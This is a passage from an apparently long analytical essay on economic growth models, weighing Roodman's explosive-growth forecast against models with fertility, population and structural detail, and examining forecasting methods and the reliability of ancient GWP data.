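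Davidson has two further doubts about the model. It implies that a law against new firms would send output to infinity, which would mean that the freedom to start businesses does enormous harm to long-run welfare. It also implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, whereas in reality a few large companies dominate industries such as search engines, chip production and pharmaceuticals. The second objection is weaker if the model's "firms" stand for products. The paper still made Davidson slightly more inclined to expect exponential growth, because it describes a pressure that could hold an economy near a balance that would otherwise look like a coincidence.

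### When more output meant more people

The models so far leave the long acceleration before 1900 unexplained. Michael Kremer's 1993 model explains it with the subsistence assumption that Solow had set aside. In the version that Davidson analyses, it has three equations. P is population, m is the share of output that goes to land, and the amount of land is fixed at 1:

Y = A × P^(1−m)

P = Y / subsistence income

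growth rate of A = c × P / A^β

Suppose land's share, m, is one third and technology improves by 1%. Output rises, and people have more surviving children until income per person is back at subsistence. The population ends up about 3% larger, because it grows by 1/m times the improvement in technology. A 3% larger population produces 3% more research, but the next 1% improvement needs β% more research than the last one. Growth speeds up if 1/m is greater than β.

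With Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 3.1 for β, these models predict acceleration if 1/m, the inverse of the land share, is greater than 3.1. A land share of 10% gives 10, well above the threshold, but a share of one third gives 3, just below it. Davidson's claim that models of this type comfortably predict acceleration even with the modern estimate of β is therefore true for a small land share but not for one third, which Kremer used as a high-end figure based on sharecropping contracts.

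These equations also explain what the scale effect B could mean. If they are correct, the growth rate of both population and output varies with size to the power of

B = 1 − β × m

If land's share is one third, Roodman's estimate for population, 0.56, implies a β of about 1.3, well below 3.1. Either ideas used to get harder to find more slowly than they do now, or the fitted B includes other changes, such as better institutions.

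The choice of equation also affects whether an accelerating economy becomes infinite at a definite date. Kremer adapted his model from one that Ronald Lee published in 1988. Lee made technology growth proportional to the logarithm of population, which rises much more slowly than population. Roodman notes that output in Lee's model can grow ever faster without reaching infinity. The two models contain much the same causes, so the prediction of infinite output comes from the mathematical form, not from the idea that more people find more ideas.

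### Joining the acceleration to steady growth

Jones's 2001 model adds a fall in fertility. People divide their time between producing goods, doing research and raising children. The equation for ideas is the same as before, but population now follows

growth rate of population = h(income per person)

where h first rises and then falls. In a poor economy, extra output leads to faster population growth, more research and accelerating output, as in Kremer's model. Once people are rich enough, further increases in income lower population growth. The model then behaves much like Jones's 1995 model, with steady growth that depends on a steadily growing population.

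In Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 model, fertility depends on how fast technology is improving, not on how rich people are. A larger population produces faster technical progress, and faster progress makes education more valuable. Eventually parents respond by having fewer children and educating them for longer. Population growth slows, and the economy settles into steady growth like that in Romer's model.

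Both models link fast growth in the past to steady growth today, but their predictions about the future can differ. If fertility depends on income, it stays low while people stay rich, and slower population growth eventually slows income growth. If fertility depends on the pace of technical progress, a slowdown in progress leads people to have more children, which speeds progress up again. Economic growth would then correct itself without requiring a suspiciously exact value. Davidson accepts that this is possible in theory but finds it unconvincing, because he trusts the United Nations' projection that fertility will keep falling this century.

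He also warns against trusting either model too much, because both are fairly complicated and were designed to explain known history. A model that includes a fall in fertility because fertility fell has not predicted that fall. Including it is still useful, because it identifies something to watch. If fertility rose again in countries where progress had slowed, that would favour Galor and Weil's account.

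Most research on very long-run growth gives a larger role to a one-time change around the industrial revolution. In a model by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, for example, scarce land limits the economy until technology is good enough for firms to produce with less of it. Growth then rises to a new level. This account gives less reason to expect explosive growth but, as Davidson points out, doesn't exclude it. Anyone who thinks growth will never step up again has to explain why, given that it has done so before.

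### The link that broke around 1880

Davidson's main objection to the models that predict an explosion is that they treat population as an accumulable input. Population stopped being one in developed countries around 1880, when fertility began to fall. Extra output there now makes people richer and better educated instead of more numerous, so it no longer adds to the supply of researchers the way it once did.

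The effect on growth depends on the same comparison as in Kremer's model, but with capital included. Davidson works with a simplified version of Roodman's multi-input economy, in which research uses output instead of people's time. If capital and labour both grow with output and have a combined exponent of 0.9, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by 10%. If only capital responds, with an exponent of 0.4, output rises by about 1.7%. Growth accelerates if the percentage rise in output is greater than β, the percentage by which a 1% improvement makes the next one harder. In this model, β equals one minus the returns parameter that Roodman calculated from his fitted curve.

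| Basis for β | β | Capital and labour both respond | Only capital responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP since 10,000 BCE | 0.8 | Accelerates | Accelerates |
| Roodman's illustrative example | 1.5 | Accelerates | Accelerates |
| GWP since 1000 CE | 2.3 | Accelerates | Steady |
| American research, 1930 to 2015 | 4.0 | Accelerates | Steady |

Growth labeled "steady" here depends on population growing at a constant rate for reasons unrelated to output. In the bottom two rows, growth changes from accelerating to steady when population stops responding to output, even if nothing else changes. Davidson concludes that falling fertility, rather than the increasing difficulty of research, probably ended the acceleration.

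The top two rows do not fit this conclusion. If β is below about 1.7, capital and technology can keep growth accelerating even though population no longer responds to output. Davidson answers that growth in the leading economies has not accelerated for 120 years, so β must now be higher than that. On its own, this answer would be circular, because it infers β from the end of the acceleration, which β is meant to explain. But the American research data also support a higher β, and they do not depend on the growth curve. The argument is therefore reasonably strong for the present, but it requires poor returns to research as well as a fall in fertility.

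Davidson also acknowledges that it oversimplifies to say that Roodman's one-variable equation assumes an accumulable population. The equation only stands in for an economy with multiple inputs, and as the first row shows, the value fitted to the full record would produce acceleration in that economy even if population did not respond. The break in fertility is a reason to doubt that the fitted curve still applies, but it does not make the equation contradictory.

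Roodman also accounts for the fall in fertility. In his illustrative multi-input economy, better technology slightly weakens output's effect on population and strengthens output's effect on skills by the same degree. The simulated economy can still explode, because more output still increases population. The dispute is therefore about whether the link between output and population has weakened or disappeared.

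A break in 1880 fits the richest countries, but Roodman is modelling the world, where fertility fell much later. The global average was 4.97 births per woman in 1950–55 and 2.47 in 2015–20, according to United Nations figures. There is therefore much less evidence about global growth after the break than the 1880 date implies. But new technology comes largely from the richest countries, and Davidson argues that GWP cannot keep accelerating for long unless growth in those countries accelerates too.

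### Why steady growth is harder to explain

Roodman argues that theory poses a bigger problem for forecasts of constant growth than for forecasts of acceleration. Non-rival ideas and inputs that grow with output are enough to explain why growth sped up over thousands of years, and neither requires a parameter to take an exact value. But once every input responds to output, growth stays steady only if the inputs' effects on one another cancel exactly, which he identifies as a case of Growiec's result.

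He accepts that population growth is the most plausible source of constant exponential growth, but doubts that it fits the American record. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at a nearly constant rate. Davidson replies that other changes made up the difference. A larger share of people went into research, education improved, more countries joined the technological frontier, and employers opened skilled jobs to women and people of colour. These changes are real, but to keep growth steady they had to offset the slowdown in population growth by about the right amount for a long time, which is the kind of coincidence that counts against other models.

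Roodman and Davidson disagree less about steady growth than their forecasts suggest. Roodman thinks the steady growth of the last two centuries could be a temporary departure from acceleration or the start of a slowdown. Davidson also came to think it was more likely to be temporary, because he found so few convincing explanations for it. If a constant growth rate has no firm basis in theory, growth could slow as easily as accelerate, so Roodman's argument weakens the standard forecast without making explosive growth the natural alternative. Davidson expects a slowdown unless AI advances far enough to replace workers, and he gives only a 20% to 25% probability that the leading economies will keep growing steadily at about 2% a year until 2100.

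## Arguments about when added detail helps

Roodman fitted four parameters to 36 GWP figures. The models Davidson prefers include more causes, and therefore more assumptions that could be wrong. Statisticians and economists have argued about this trade-off for decades, mostly in the context of much shorter forecasts, and some of their arguments favour simpler models while others favour more detailed ones.

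### How a false assumption can improve a forecast

An estimate can miss the truth for two reasons. It may be wrong on average, which statisticians call bias, or it may be right on average but vary from sample to sample because of chance in the data. Its typical error combines the two:

average squared error = bias² + variance

A theorist who fixes a parameter in advance removes the variance that comes from estimating it, but adds bias if the chosen value is wrong. If the bias is small enough, the forecast improves even though the value is wrong.

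Roodman estimates the scale effect, B, with a standard error of 0.05. If his equation has the right form and his estimate is unbiased, the estimate's average squared error is 0.05², or 0.0025. Under those assumptions, a theorist who fixes B without using the data will have a smaller squared error than this only if the chosen value is within 0.05 of the true one.

| Theorist's mistake about B | Squared error of the theorist's value | Average squared error of the estimate | Better choice |
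|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | Theory |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | Equal |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | Estimate |

Fixing B by theory is better whenever the theory is wrong by less than 0.05. The theory can be further off if the estimate it replaces is noisier. Kremer's least-squares method had a standard error of 0.136 in Roodman's simulations, so a theoretical value could be wrong by almost 0.14 and still be better than that method's estimate.

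Existing theory gives a less precise value for B than Roodman's estimate does. His formula linking B to the returns on research gives 0.50 if returns are constant, 0.39 under the assumption in his illustrative economy, and 0.15 with the American research data. That range of 0.35 is seven times the standard error of his estimate. The estimate is therefore the better choice for the average B over the last twelve thousand years.

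If B has fallen to 0.15, Roodman's estimate has a bias of 0.40 when used to forecast the next century, and its average squared error is 0.1625. A theoretical guess that missed by 0.2 would have a squared error of only 0.04. The standard error of 0.05 reflects only variance, so it does not show this bias.

Squared error may also be the wrong measure. *Economic theory and forecasting* (Giacomini, 2015), a review of whether theory helps forecasters, gives an example about interest rates on bonds of different lengths. Andrea Carriero and Raffaella Giacomini tested a theoretical restriction that rules out riskless profits. The restriction helped no more than simplifications without that theory, such as assuming that rates follow a random walk, when forecasts were judged by squared error, but it was useful when they were judged by the profits of an investor who used them.

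A user of a growth model may care more about the date of an explosion than about B, and the same error in B can shift that date by very different amounts. Starting from growth of 2.9% a year, lowering B from 0.55 to 0.50 delays the explosion by about six years, while lowering it from 0.15 to 0.10 delays it by about 115 years.

These results also weaken the common argument that a theory-driven model's assumptions are likely to be true if it forecasts well. Giacomini points out that in a large model any simplification can reduce variance, whether or not it has a basis in theory. A true restriction may not improve forecasts at all. Christopher Sims had already used the point about simplification to explain why economists found large models useful without believing their assumptions. In *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980), he added that modellers would probably notice and remove very false restrictions,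 because these would fit the data badly. That safeguard fails when an assumption is roughly true for most of the record and becomes false near the end, as the link between output and population did.

### Overfitting and the cost of a parameter

Free parameters can also follow chance movements in the data, a problem called overfitting. A curve with 36 free parameters could pass through all 36 of Roodman's GWP figures and still be useless for predicting the next one. In 1973, the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a way to correct for this when comparing models:

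score = log of the highest likelihood − number of fitted parameters

The likelihood measures how probable the model makes the observed data. An extra parameter almost always raises it, even when the parameter has no real meaning. Subtracting one point from the natural log of the likelihood for each parameter offsets the average false gain. A new parameter then improves the score only if it multiplies the likelihood by more than about 2.7.

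In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*, Forster and Sober (1994) argued that data can support one form of curve over another, because Akaike's method estimates how accurately each will predict. The traditional view was that data cannot show which form a curve should take, so the choice has to rest on simplicity, prior probabilities or background theory. On Forster and Sober's view, predictive accuracy can justify a preference for simple models.

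The criterion would probably favor dropping depreciation from Roodman's model. His estimate of it is less than one standard error from zero, so removing it would lower the log-likelihood by roughly half a point at most and reduce the penalty by a full point. His multi-input economy has 16 parameters, four for each input: an investment rate, a depreciation rate, an exponent for the input's effect on output, and another for technology's effect on reinvestment. Fitting them all would add at least 12 parameters to his four, so the criterion would favor the larger model only if its likelihood were more than 160,000 times higher. A series of 36 figures for a single variable is unlikely to support such a large improvement.

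But the penalty applies only to parameters that the modeller adjusts to fit the series. An economist can estimate capital's share of income from national accounts, returns to research from research spending, and fertility from birth records. Structural detail estimated this way adds evidence that the GWP series does not contain. The benefit disappears if the modeller tries several values and keeps the one that matches history best, as Jones did with a central parameter in his model. Choosing the equations after seeing the history is also a kind of fitting, and a parameter count does not include it.

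Akaike's score also estimates accuracy on new data from the same process that produced the old data, so it guards well against mistaking noise for a pattern but not against a change in the process.

### The chance that every assumption is true

A model with many assumptions is unlikely to be right in every respect. If eight assumptions are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is 0.9⁸, or 43%. With 16 such assumptions, it is 19%.

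Assumptions about one economy are rarely independent, which can make them more or less likely to all be true. If eight assumptions each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true could be as high as 90%, if they are always true or false together, or as low as 20%, if no two are ever false at once. Sims warned about a related problem in models that economists build one equation at a time. An economist studying the demand for meat can reasonably leave out the price of shoes. But if every equation omits the prices of other goods, the whole system may imply that households that spend more on meat don't cut back on anything else, even though each omission looks reasonable on its own.

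The 43% is the chance that the whole model is true, but its forecast can still be good if some of its assumptions are false. The forecast's reliability depends on how many of those assumptions it needs. Solow's forecast of long-run growth does not depend on the saving rate, while Romer's forecast of steady growth depends on one exact parameter value. If each false assumption has an even chance of ruining the forecast, the probability that none of the eight assumptions ruins it is 0.95⁸, or 66%.

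A simpler model's assumptions may also be harder to see. A world of 1 billion people earning $50,000 each and a world of 10 billion people earning $5,000 each have the same GWP, so Roodman's equation gives them the same expected growth rate and spread of outcomes. In Jones's model they would grow differently, because the poorer world has more potential researchers and different birth rates. A forecaster who uses only GWP assumes that the mix of people and income does not matter, or that it will keep changing as it did in the past. This assumption is easy to overlook because the equation has no term for population.

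Davidson describes the same trade-off for theorists. Making more inputs endogenous makes a model more debatable but may let it explain more. The added equations also let critics identify which claim they reject.

Roodman also leaves out detail because he presents his model as an "outside view", a forecast based on how often similar things have happened before rather than on the particulars of the present case (the "inside view"). He cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that adding an outside view to an inside one improves accuracy. The comparison is loose, because someone planning a building can look at how hundreds of other building projects turned out, but there is only one world economy, so Roodman has to use its own past as the set of similar cases. This assumes that the future resembles the past in the ways that matter for growth. He says the outside view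 may add something to the inside view, but does not claim that it should override it.

### When the behaviour behind a fitted relation changes

Robert Lucas made the best-known argument for structural detail in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He argued that the equations of an economic model summarise people's decisions, and that people decide differently when the conditions they face change. A change in policy will therefore alter the equations that economists estimated before it.

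His main example was the relation between inflation and output. Sellers see the price of their own product before they learn about prices in general. When all prices rise unexpectedly, some sellers mistake general inflation for higher demand for their goods, so they produce more. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5%, and people expect inflation of 2%. Output is then 1% above normal in years with 4% inflation and 1% below normal in years with no inflation. An economist who fits a line to these years might conclude that permanent inflation of 6% would keep output 2% above normal. But once sellers expect 6%, they no longer mistake it for higher demand, and output returns to normal.

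A fitted trend can forecast well but become unreliable when someone acts on the forecast. Lucas accepted that the large models of his time predicted the next few quarters well, partly because forecasters often re-estimated the equations, adjusted them after recent errors and ignored data from before 1947. He argued that this success was no evidence about what would happen under a different policy. Similarly, correctly predicting 3% GWP growth next year does not establish that a model can predict growth in 2080.

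Lucas's reasoning about government policy also applies to the worldwide fall in fertility. No policy caused that fall, but parents' decisions are part of what B summarises. If Galor and Weil are right that faster technical progress led parents to have fewer children, the acceleration in GWP eventually changed the behaviour that had produced it. A curve fitted mostly to data from earlier centuries still reflects the old behaviour.

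Davidson argues that growth models usually work only in limited conditions. He therefore takes slow growth since 1900 as confirmation that the explosive models apply only when population responds to output, not as evidence against the models themselves. Narrowing a model's scope after it has failed can protect it from any evidence, but the defence is more convincing here because birth records show the change in fertility independently of the growth figures.

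Theory could be most useful for finding relations that stay stable when others break down, and Giacomini suggests that it may help forecasters do this. But she concludes that economists have not yet settled whether theory describes how variables change over time better than purely statistical models do.

### Whether the theorist's equations are credible

To replace a fitted relation with its causes, a theorist must first separate those causes, which economists call identification. For example, estimating how price affects the demand for coffee requires something that shifts supply without shifting demand. Frost in Brazil damages the crop and doesn't change how much Americans like coffee. But Sims objected to the assumption that it leaves demand unchanged, because Americans who read about a frost may stock up before the price rises. Christiano (2012) uses the same example to explain why Sims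 thought such assumptions were not credible.

Sims thought that large economic models depended on many assumptions of this kind. The FRB-MIT model of the American economy treated more than 90 variables as exogenous. Many of these, including farm prices and export volume, were treated this way only because explaining them would have taken too much work. Sims (1982) accepted that such simplifications might help a forecasting model, but he objected that economists had chosen them to avoid conflict with the data and then treated them as prior knowledge.

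Sims's alternative was the vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from the past values of all the variables, with few restrictions from theory. Leamer (1985) accepted that these models could forecast well. But he noted that Sims and others also drew causal conclusions from them, such as what would have happened under a different monetary policy. A model with little theory is a weak basis for such conclusions.

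Lucas and Sims disagreed less than their followers sometimes imply. Sims had no doubt that economists need a model of expectations to choose between policy rules. But he thought most practical decisions were smaller than a choice between rules, and he used a sales tax to explain the difference. If the tax has often changed for reasons unrelated to the market, a fitted relation can predict the effect of changing it again. If no such tax has ever existed, economists need to know supply and demand separately to predict its effect.

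The fall in fertility is a good reason to model population separately. Before the nineteenth century, the world economy had no long period in which people grew steadily richer and had fewer children, so the older data cannot show what growth looks like under those conditions.

It is not a good reason to trust any particular equation for fertility. Jones's model explains fertility mainly by income, and Galor and Weil's mainly by the pace of technical progress. Each leaves out the other's main cause, although incomes, technology, education and child survival all improved over the same period. Sims's objection to the coffee example therefore applies to both. In Roodman's multi-input economy, each doubling of technology cuts output's effect on population by about 7%, a figure he chose as an illustration and did not estimate.

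Theory-driven models may face Lucas's objection too. Grossman reports in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that Thomas Cooley and two colleagues found the method Lucas recommended vulnerable to the logic of his own critique. Growth models have a similar weakness. Jones assumed a fixed link between income and fertility, but the way parents respond to income could change if, for example, governments made it much cheaper to raise children.

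For growth forecasts, this favours a modest amount of structural detail. A forecaster can make population a separate variable and try several paths for it without claiming to know why fertility fell. Well-recorded facts about births support doing this, but they cannot confirm the assumptions that a full theory of fertility adds.

### What random shocks leave out

A model that includes detailed randomness gives probabilities that anyone can compare with what happened, which a single-line projection does not. If the model's predicted spread is right, about a fifth of outcomes should fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions. Roodman reports that most of his observations fall in that band. He presents this as a good fit, but it also means that his model usually predicts a wider spread than history shows.

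However, every probability in such a model depends on its equation being correct. Taken literally, for example, Roodman's model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite. The true chance is 100%, because infinite output is impossible.

The figure of 1 in 10^69 for the chance of no explosion is just as unreliable if "explosion" means a very large acceleration in growth. Suppose a forecaster is 99% sure of Roodman's equation and thinks that, if it is wrong, there is an even chance of no such acceleration. The overall chance of no acceleration is then 0.5%, or 1 in 200, and almost all of it comes from doubt about the equation. To believe a figure near 1 in 10^69, the forecaster would have to be almost perfectly certain of the equation. Nobody has that much confidence in a model of the world economy, and adding more shocks of the same kind would not provide it.

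Independent shocks also cannot represent a lasting change in growth. If an economy grows by 3% a year on average, with random shocks that typically move growth by two percentage points, good and bad years partly cancel out. After a century, the economy is usually within about 20% of its expected size. If growth instead falls permanently from 3% to 1%, the economy ends the century 86% smaller than it would have been. A model with only independent shocks would give that outcome almost no probability, even though its yearly shocks are typically as large as the permanent change.

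A modeller can also let the parameters vary. Lucas discusses a method by Cooley and Edward Prescott in which each parameter takes a small random step every period. The steps accumulate, so the model can forecast next year well and still have unlimited uncertainty about the distant future. Letting B vary this way would reflect the uncertainty about long-run growth better than a single fixed value. But Lucas warned that parameters often drift for systematic reasons, and that ignoring those reasons leads to large errors in long-term forecasts. If B moves at random, a rise is as likely as a fall. Lower fertility is a reason to expect a fall, and AI able to replace workers would be a reason to expect a rise. To use these reasons, a forecaster has to look at causes that the GWP series does not record.

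## What a short and uncertain growth record can settle

To estimate how often long-run growth changes pace, a forecaster needs a record with many such changes, but the GWP series has only a few. Roodman's preferred sample has just 36 figures for 12,000 years. Of these, 21 are from before 1500, and only eight cover the ten thousand years before the Common Era.

The table divides his series into periods that bring out the main changes in growth.

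| Period | Steps between figures | Average GWP growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 1 | 0.005% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 4 | 0.06% |
| 1000–200 BCE | 2 | 0.14% |
| 200 BCE–1000 CE | 9 | 0.05% |
| 1000–1500 | 5 | 0.17% |
| 1500–1820 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 1820–1913 | 2 | 1.4% |
| 1913–1950 | 2 | 1.8% |
| 1950–2019 | 7 | 3.9% |

Growth rose unevenly, falling by about two-thirds after 200 BCE and staying low for twelve centuries. Its largest proportional increases came after 5000 BCE, as farming spread, and after 1820, with industrialisation.

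The 35 steps also contain less information than 35 independent observations would. If the diffusion model fully described history, unusually fast growth in one step would not help predict growth in the next. Roodman tested this and found that unusually fast or slow steps tend to be followed by more of the same, a pattern so strong that chance alone would produce it only 0.7% of the time.

He also cannot repeat the test on another economy. He considered treating the continents as separate cases before 1500, when they had little contact. But Eurasia dominates the world total throughout, and his main source has only seven population figures for the Americas before contact with Europe.

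### Where the early figures come from

Estimates of population and income per person before 1500 are both uncertain. For population between 10,000 BCE and 1400 CE, Roodman uses a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. World totals from different authors rarely differ by more than 30%, but he warns that they are not independent, because the authors copied and adjusted one another's figures. Angus Maddison, whose income estimates Roodman also uses, drew heavily on the same atlas for his pre-1500 work, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

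Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) reviews the evidence on premodern growth. Kremer took his population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE from the atlas that Roodman also uses. As far as Garfinkel could tell, those figures all go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book.

The economist J. Bradford De Long noted in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998) that one author's population estimate for about 5000 BCE is some eight times higher than the others. That would mean about 40 million people instead of Roodman's 5 million. Population would then have grown 0.05% a year before 5000 BCE and under 0.01% a year for the next four thousand years, so the first acceleration in the series would become a slowdown. One outlying estimate is weak evidence, but the first acceleration depends heavily on the population figure for 5000 BCE.

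For income, Roodman uses Maddison's estimates for 1 CE, 1000 and 1500 onwards, and assumes that people in 10,000 BCE lived at subsistence, on $400 a year. He fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that the logarithm of income changed in proportion to the logarithm of population. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, for example, population rose 42-fold and income rose by 17%, so he adds about 0.04% to income for each 1% rise in population. Between 1000 and 1500, he adds 0.64% for each 1% rise.

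This method can get the direction of a change wrong. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death, when fewer people shared the land. In Roodman's series, world income per person falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400 because population fell. He filled in income this way for 18 of his 21 GWP figures before 1500.

The income assumptions have little effect on estimated GWP growth before 1 CE, nearly all of which comes from population. They matter more later, as income accounts for about two-fifths of GWP growth between 1000 and 1500. Maddison's estimates for those two dates therefore have a large influence, and the interpolation determines how that growth is spread over the five centuries.

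De Long instead estimated early incomes by applying a later relation between population growth and income to earlier periods. From the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. Roodman objects that incomes were escaping subsistence in the later period but were tied to it in the earlier one. Both series rest on an assumed link between population and income, so fitting either one doesn't support a growth theory that predicts such a link.

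Newer compilations do not solve the problem. The world series in Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, updated in July 2026, begins only in 1 CE.

### Which errors matter

Roodman takes his error ranges from HYDE, a database that climate modellers use. They are ±100% in 10,000 BCE, ±75% in 1 CE, ±25% in 1700, ±5% in 1900 and ±1% from 2000. HYDE's makers do not say how likely the true value is to fall within these ranges. If h is the error range as a fraction, Roodman gives each figure this weight:

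weight = 1 / (1 + 2h²)

The figure for 10,000 BCE therefore counts a third as much as a modern one, and the figure for 1700 about 89% as much.

To test the effect of errors, he fitted the model again with every GWP figure divided by e^h, and then with every figure multiplied by e^h. This changes the figure for 10,000 BCE by a factor of 2.7 and the figure for 1700 by a factor of 1.3. He also tried De Long's series, which ends in 2000, and compared it with his own series cut off at the same date.

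| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred series to 2019 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Figures scaled down, early ones most | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Figures scaled up, early ones most | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred series to 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's series to 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Large errors in the ancient figures barely change the forecast date, because the forecast starts from present GWP and depends mainly on how the equation behaves at modern levels. Ending the preferred series in 2000 instead of 2019 makes more difference, moving the median 16 years earlier even though it removes only two figures.

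These checks miss some important errors. Scaling moves all the early figures in the same direction, but real errors could make one figure too high and the next too low. De Long's series changes the incomes but takes its population figures from Kremer, who used the same atlas. Every row of the table also assumes that Roodman's equation has the right form.

An error in the data for a single date can remove the acceleration before 1500. The next table shows the result of raising only the population figure for 1 CE, which also raises GWP for that year.

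| Population in 1 CE | Population growth per year, 10,000 BCE–1 CE | Population growth per year, 1–1500 CE | GWP growth per year, 10,000 BCE–1 CE | GWP growth per year, 1–1500 CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.037% | 0.064% | 0.039% | 0.084% |
| 50% higher | 0.041% | 0.037% | 0.043% | 0.056% |
| 75% higher | 0.043% | 0.027% | 0.045% | 0.046% |

If the true population was 50% higher than estimated, population growth slowed slightly after 1 CE instead of speeding up. GWP still accelerates because Maddison's income estimates rise by a third between 1 CE and 1500. If the true population was 75% higher, the edge of HYDE's range, GWP barely accelerates either. If it was lower than estimated, the acceleration was stronger than it looks.

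### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

Garfinkel asked whether such data can distinguish between two accounts of history. In one, growth tends to speed up as the economy gets bigger, with random interruptions. In the other, growth was slow until the centuries around the industrial revolution, when it moved to a faster pace because something removed a barrier or created a new feedback. He concluded that the evidence fits a one-off transition at least as well as a long acceleration, and that the data are too poor to show which account is right.

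When Garfinkel fitted an accelerating equation to population figures up to 1700, his confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean no acceleration. Roodman's much stronger result comes from a series that includes the industrial revolution. Roodman's test against constant growth does not help to choose between Garfinkel's two accounts, because neither assumes constant growth throughout history.

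Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, the value in Kremer's theory, which means that the growth rate doubles whenever the economy doubles. Roodman replied that the important question is whether B is above zero, since any positive value leads to an explosion if the equation continues to hold. Garfinkel agreed, but said that with perfect data he would call the period from 5000 BCE to 1700 consistent with the theory only if the estimate of B was not significantly below 0.5. His own interval ends at almost exactly 0.5, so the early data neither establish acceleration as strong as Roodman found nor clearly rule it out.

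Roodman also defended modeling randomness explicitly. If a forecaster puts no limits on the errors, any curve fits any history, because the errors absorb whatever the curve misses. Once the forecaster specifies how the errors should behave, a bad curve can be detected, for example because it is too low for several steps in a row. This is an advantage of stochastic detail, and it helped Roodman find a flaw in his own model, whose errors cluster. He accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes.

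Before looking at the data, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought continuous acceleration more plausible than three separate exponential trends. The three-trend account needs more parameters and fits the period since 1500 badly. He agreed that the figures between 1 CE and 1500 are probably too noisy to show acceleration, but noted that they are also some of the main evidence against it, because growth in that period was slower than a smooth curve predicts. Removing them therefore increases uncertainty without favouring either account.

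Garfinkel relies partly on evidence other than the world totals. Most of the key inventions of the industrial revolution came from Britain, while China, with about 30 times as many people, made little technical progress in the same period. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history, and a difference in population cannot explain that. These comparisons are good evidence that institutions and other local conditions can hold growth back, but they do not establish that such barriers fell everywhere at once, which a sharp change in world growth would require.

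Roodman answers that economists usually count institutions and culture as part of technology, and that a larger population may try out more of them. That is possible, but defining technology so broadly makes the theory harder to test, because the term then includes almost anything that raises output.

The choice between the two accounts affects the forecast less than it might seem. Garfinkel suggests that if growth has already jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump is above 50%. But his figure has no deadline. The chance of a jump by 2100 depends on how a forecaster measures the time between jumps. If a jump is equally likely in any year, two jumps in 12,000 years imply a chance of about 1% by 2100. If a jump is equally likely in each doubling of GWP, the chance is about one in three, because GWP doubled between 15 and 16 times over the same period and would double about three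 more times by 2100 at 3% growth. The record has too few jumps to show which measure is right.

Roodman argues that even a small chance of very fast growth should widen a forecast. His equation gives future output an infinite average value, so a forecaster who gives it even slight weight alongside a conventional forecast gets an infinite average too. That average is useless as a guide, because it comes from the impossible part of the equation and is the same whether the weight is 50% or one in a billion. The argument for a wider forecast does not depend on the average being infinite.

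### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson had already modelled history as a series of jumps in the growth rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) adds together several exponential curves, which he calls growth modes, each growing at its own constant rate. A fast-growing curve that starts very small has no visible effect for a long time, then overtakes the others and determines how fast the whole economy grows. Hanson fitted four such curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years, most of them from De Long.

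| Growth mode | Time to double | When it became the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for his model of jumps between growth modes, compared with 10% for the best smoothly accelerating curve, which reached infinity in 2004. His model has eight free parameters, a starting size and a growth rate for each mode, while the accelerating curve has three. The extra parameters alone probably do not explain so large an improvement. But the accelerating curve has no lasting shocks, whereas Roodman's diffusion model can drift from its expected path for centuries. The better fit therefore does not show that jumps describe history better than acceleration with shocks.

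Hanson also fitted a version with only three modes and two extra parameters that control how sharply one mode gives way to the next. It has the same number of parameters in total and an average error of 1.7%. In this version, the industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years instead of every 15, and becomes the largest in 2020 instead of 1903. Two models that fit the past almost equally well therefore give different eventual growth rates for the present mode.

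He then assumed that the next mode would speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones had. In the three-mode version, which he prefers, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The range is narrow because the three past speed-ups were similar in size, but three is a very small sample. One of them is a comparison between the growth of animal brains and the growth of early human output, which are different things.

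The hunting mode also has a data problem. Hanson used an estimate of 500,000 people in about 750,000 BCE. Roodman repeated the original calculation and found that its inputs give 9.65 million. When he wrote to the paper's author, Kenneth Weiss, Weiss readily assumed that it contained an error. If the corrected figure and the usual estimate for 10,000 BCE were both right, the population would have shrunk by more than half between those dates, which does not fit a mode of steady growth. Neither the original figure nor the corrected one is reliable enough to support a precise growth rate.

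Hanson tested both versions on data that ended in 1900. The four-mode version predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and the three-mode version predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. This result supports the four-mode version, but it concerns a transition that had already begun, so it gives little reason to trust a forecast of when a new mode will start.

Roodman objects that Hanson's model includes almost no theory. Taken literally, the model implies that the industrial economy already existed in miniature among our ape-like ancestors and took two million years to become visible. A model that linked each new mode to the size or technology of the economy would avoid this. Hanson mentions that possibility but did not build it into his equations.

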